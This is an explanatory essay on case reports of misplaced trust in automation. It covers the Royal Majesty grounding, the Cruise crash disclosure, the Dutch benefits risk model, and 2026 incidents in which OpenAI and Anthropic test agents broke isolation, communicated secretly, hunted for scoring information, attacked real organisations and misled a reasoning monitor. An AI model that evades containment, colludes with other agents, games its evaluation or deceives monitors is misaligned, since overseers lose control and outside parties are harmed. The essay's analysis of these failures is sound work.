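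## Incident reports and what followed them

When a delegated task ends in an accident, investigators can often establish things that surveys and usage records leave out, such as what people were relying on, what they could have checked, and who first knew that something was wrong. Case reports are therefore good evidence of how trust goes wrong, but poor evidence of how often it does, because uneventful operations don't get long reports. A case also cannot show what would have happened if people had relied on the machine less, since a person doing the job by hand might have made some other mistake.

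### The Royal Majesty

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty became the field's standard example of overtrust. The ship had been in service for only three years and carried the most modern navigation equipment, according to *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*. An autopilot steered it along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. In June 1995 the ship left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. Shortly afterwards, the receiver lost its satellite signals because the antenna had come away from its cable (Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn, 2003). The receiver began to estimate the ship's position from speed and heading, and the autopilot followed these estimates until the ship ran aground near Nantucket.

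The ship was then about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the cruise line. Nobody died or was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The error had grown by only about half a mile an hour. The officers plotted the ship's position regularly, but they took it from the GPS that also fed the autopilot, so their checks could not reveal the error. A second receiver on the bridge, which used radio signals from land, would have shown the difference. A shallow-water alarm stayed silent because nobody had reset it from zero to three metres on leaving Bermuda, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*. Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead". The second officer acknowledged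 the report but did nothing, according to the first part, *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*.

Years of good service may have made the warning easier to dismiss. But by the rule of three, even 150 crossings without a GPS failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as one crossing in 50. Those crossings would also have given the officers no practice in recognising a failure, which the receiver showed as a few small letters.

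The board named the officers' "overreliance on the automated features of the integrated bridge system" as a probable cause, but also blamed their training and the system's design, so complacency only partly explains the grounding. The board did not measure whether officers elsewhere relied on GPS less afterwards. It is not obvious that they should have, since older methods also carried risks. The tanker *Argo Merchant*, whose crew navigated by such methods, ran aground and broke up in 1976 close to where the ship passed less than two hours before its own grounding.

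### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, and Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Cruise said the car could not have avoided hitting her. But its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

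Pedestrians relied on the car's software, while regulators relied on Cruise, because the company held the video and decided how to explain it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to play the full video at meetings with regulators, but that connection problems sometimes prevented this. According to Fortune (2024), staff never mentioned the dragging aloud, preferring to let the "video speak for itself", and showed reporters an incomplete version. Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise's leadership and judgment but found no intentional deceit (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

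That finding would be more credible from an investigator with no ties to the company. The law scholar Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the investigating firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. The investigators documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's.

In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the dragging raised doubts about Cruise's ability, and the company's silence about it raised doubts about its integrity. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. This one case can't show whether a full account on the first day would have prevented the suspension.

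Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). It also laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff. Cruise later paid about $2 million in penalties to federal and state authorities, which mattered less than losing its permits. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

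Waymo kept operating, and it publishes its crash counts alongside estimates of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same cities. In a 2025 journal article covering 56.7 million miles with no human driver, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, reported 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Outsiders can check the crash counts against reports that companies must file with the federal government, but the estimates for human drivers depend more on the researchers' choices.

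That article covered too few miles to compare death rates, because deaths are rare. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'.

Waymo reported about 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024 and more than 400,000 in February 2026. Comparing two companies isn't enough to show whether Waymo's openness caused this growth, because Waymo also had different software and a richer owner, and it never had to explain a crash like Cruise's. The number of rides also depends on fleet size and how many cities allow the cars, as well as on whether people trust them.

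### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a model that learned from past cases to give applications for childcare benefits a risk score. Staff then checked the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. In 2020, the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related uses of nationality data.

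Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who checked an application did not know why its score was high, so they could not tell whether the score reflected a real inconsistency or only the applicant's foreign nationality.

A model like this can also lead to checks that appear to confirm its predictions. Suppose 5% of applications contain errors, whatever the applicant's nationality, and staff check 100 applications from foreigners and 20 from Dutch citizens. They will find about five errors in the first group and one in the second. If the model learns from the number of errors rather than the share, it will keep selecting more foreigners for checks. The official findings don't establish that this happened in the Netherlands, but this possibility means an agency can't judge such a model by the number of errors found in the applications it selects.

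The algorithm affected which parents were likely to be investigated, but it was not the main cause of their financial ruin, because people decided how much an investigation would cost a parent. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee concentrated on the severity of the rules and of the officials, ministers and courts that applied them. A parent who could not prove that she had paid a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. Many parents also came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies rather than because of a risk score.

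Journalists, members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the parents uncovered much of the scandal, while the tax authority withheld information. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. The tax authority stopped using the model. The Netherlands later created a public register of government algorithms and set up a department in its data protection authority to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. These changes make algorithms easier to question, but they don't measure whether officials now follow risk scores less readily.

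### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had turned off safeguards used in its released products and was relying on isolation to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated anyway, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they kept trying.

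OpenAI had evidence that the isolation was failing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, security staff began repairing the faults they knew about, and the tests then resumed. The people leading that response did not know about the message board. In a formal model of trust, every observed failure lowers the estimate of reliability, but in a company this happens only if the person who saw the failure tells the person who decides whether to continue.

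OpenAI also had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors after learning what to look for.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave the first public account of a break-in by AI agents of unknown origin, which the company had already stopped. OpenAI says that its own security alert came on 19 July, that staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified the company and went public on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a different order of events, saying that OpenAI claims it learned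 of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it.

In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its brief first announcement. Forlini (2026) drew the contrast in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own (both lengths from Fortune, 2026).

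### Anthropic's second look

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation during an exercise. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

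In that first account, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It listed this as one difference between its case and OpenAI's. Anthropic withdrew the claim in September. After editing the records and rerunning the models from various points, it concluded that the models had discounted plain evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The most troubling case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept taking harmful actions in reruns even when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was not simulated.

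Anthropic admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what the model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". People can make the same error when they read an agent's explanation of its work, and so can monitoring software. In a later test, Mythos 5's reasoning also convinced one of Anthropic's newer monitors that no real harm was taking place.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
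|---|---|---|
| Earliest break-in now known | July 2026, for the Hugging Face attack | January 2026 |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, after searching old records |
| First public account | 21 July | 30 July |
| Outside investigators' access | Six days on site, mostly for the events of one week | Eight weeks, with an option to extend, including records from other periods |
| What changed later | It disclosed further incidents | It added a fourth incident and withdrew its first explanation |

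The comparison doesn't favour one company throughout. OpenAI's agents did more damage, and OpenAI gave METR narrower terms, keeping the right to remove any non-public information. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important except where the report noted it. The NTSB did not need the cruise line's invitation to investigate, but METR relied on being invited, and it acknowledged that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by thinking about whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

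Anthropic was franker about its own mistake, but it did not notice the January break-in for about seven months, and its first search missed it. It might not have looked if OpenAI had said nothing. According to The Decoder, METR now wants companies to log such incidents routinely and have outsiders investigate or review the worst ones.

Anthropic's figures also show why it is hard to calculate a useful rate from incident reports. In July it reported six harmful runs among 141,006 reviewed, or one in about 23,500. In September it reported seven after searching roughly 481 million records, which would be one in about 69 million. Most of the added records were of work in which a break-in was never likely, so the difference does not mean that the agents had become 3,000 times safer. Neither figure shows how often agents broke in during tests where they were stuck and had internet access, which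 is the rate that would help someone decide whether to run another test.

### Consequences for the companies

In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued on 16 November. Its attorney general argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered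 changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

These are allegations, and a count of 80 means little without information on how serious each incident was. If both numbers are right, customers who judged OpenAI's record by its public statements would have known about roughly a third of the incidents.

California is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. OpenAI's own investigation used computing time worth $4 million to $15 million, according to experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works.

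OpenAI had already restricted its agents by then. It quarantined the model most responsible, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If a severe alert arrives and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the work. These measures reduced the agents' autonomy and hindered the company's research, though the evidence for them is OpenAI's own description.

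In August, shortly after its first disclosure, Anthropic gave ordinary users' agents more freedom by making auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans. The two decisions may be consistent, because the models in the incidents had been instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use. But when it tested auto mode's safety check on its three main incidents, the check would have blocked only two. Anthropic published that result in September, so programmers who kept the default setting in August could not have known this.

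VentureBeat's surveys can't show whether the break-ins made companies warier of agents. Usage records for the same customers from June to September would be much better evidence.

### Who has to answer under EU law

The pedestrian in San Francisco, the Dutch parents and Hugging Face had not chosen to rely on the systems that harmed them. Someone deciding whether to delegate has little financial reason to consider losses like theirs unless the law makes her, or the system's maker, pay for them. The European Union has two main sets of rules on this, one meant to ensure that a person can step in and the other setting out when a manufacturer must pay.

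Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The people overseeing them must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, a risk named in the Act. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

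The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in 2026, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Dutch risk model would probably have counted as high-risk, and officials who could not see the reasons for a score could hardly have overseen the model as Article 14 requires. But giving people the power to override a system doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. Anthropic's paid testers could refuse any command, yet they approved most of the dangerous ones. If having a person in place is enough to comply with the law, that person may become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The Act also requires that the person have training and authority, which offers some protection,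 depending on how strictly regulators enforce it. Article 14 would not have applied to OpenAI's July tests, even in Europe, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

The revised Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise later through updates or a system's continued learning, as long as the product remains under their control.

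It would be hard for a claimant who has never seen an AI system's records to prove that the system was defective. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This would give a company in Cruise's position a strong reason to hand over the whole video.

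The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A pedestrian dragged by a driverless car could therefore claim compensation. The Dutch parents could not have used it to recover their benefits, because their loss was purely financial and came from decisions by the state. Hugging Face could not use it either, because only individuals can claim.

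For the same reason, the directive would not help the programmer's employer if a coding agent deleted the firm's customer records. It also excludes data used for professional purposes. The firm would have to rely on its contract with the agent's maker, or on ordinary national liability law, where it might have to prove that the maker was at fault.
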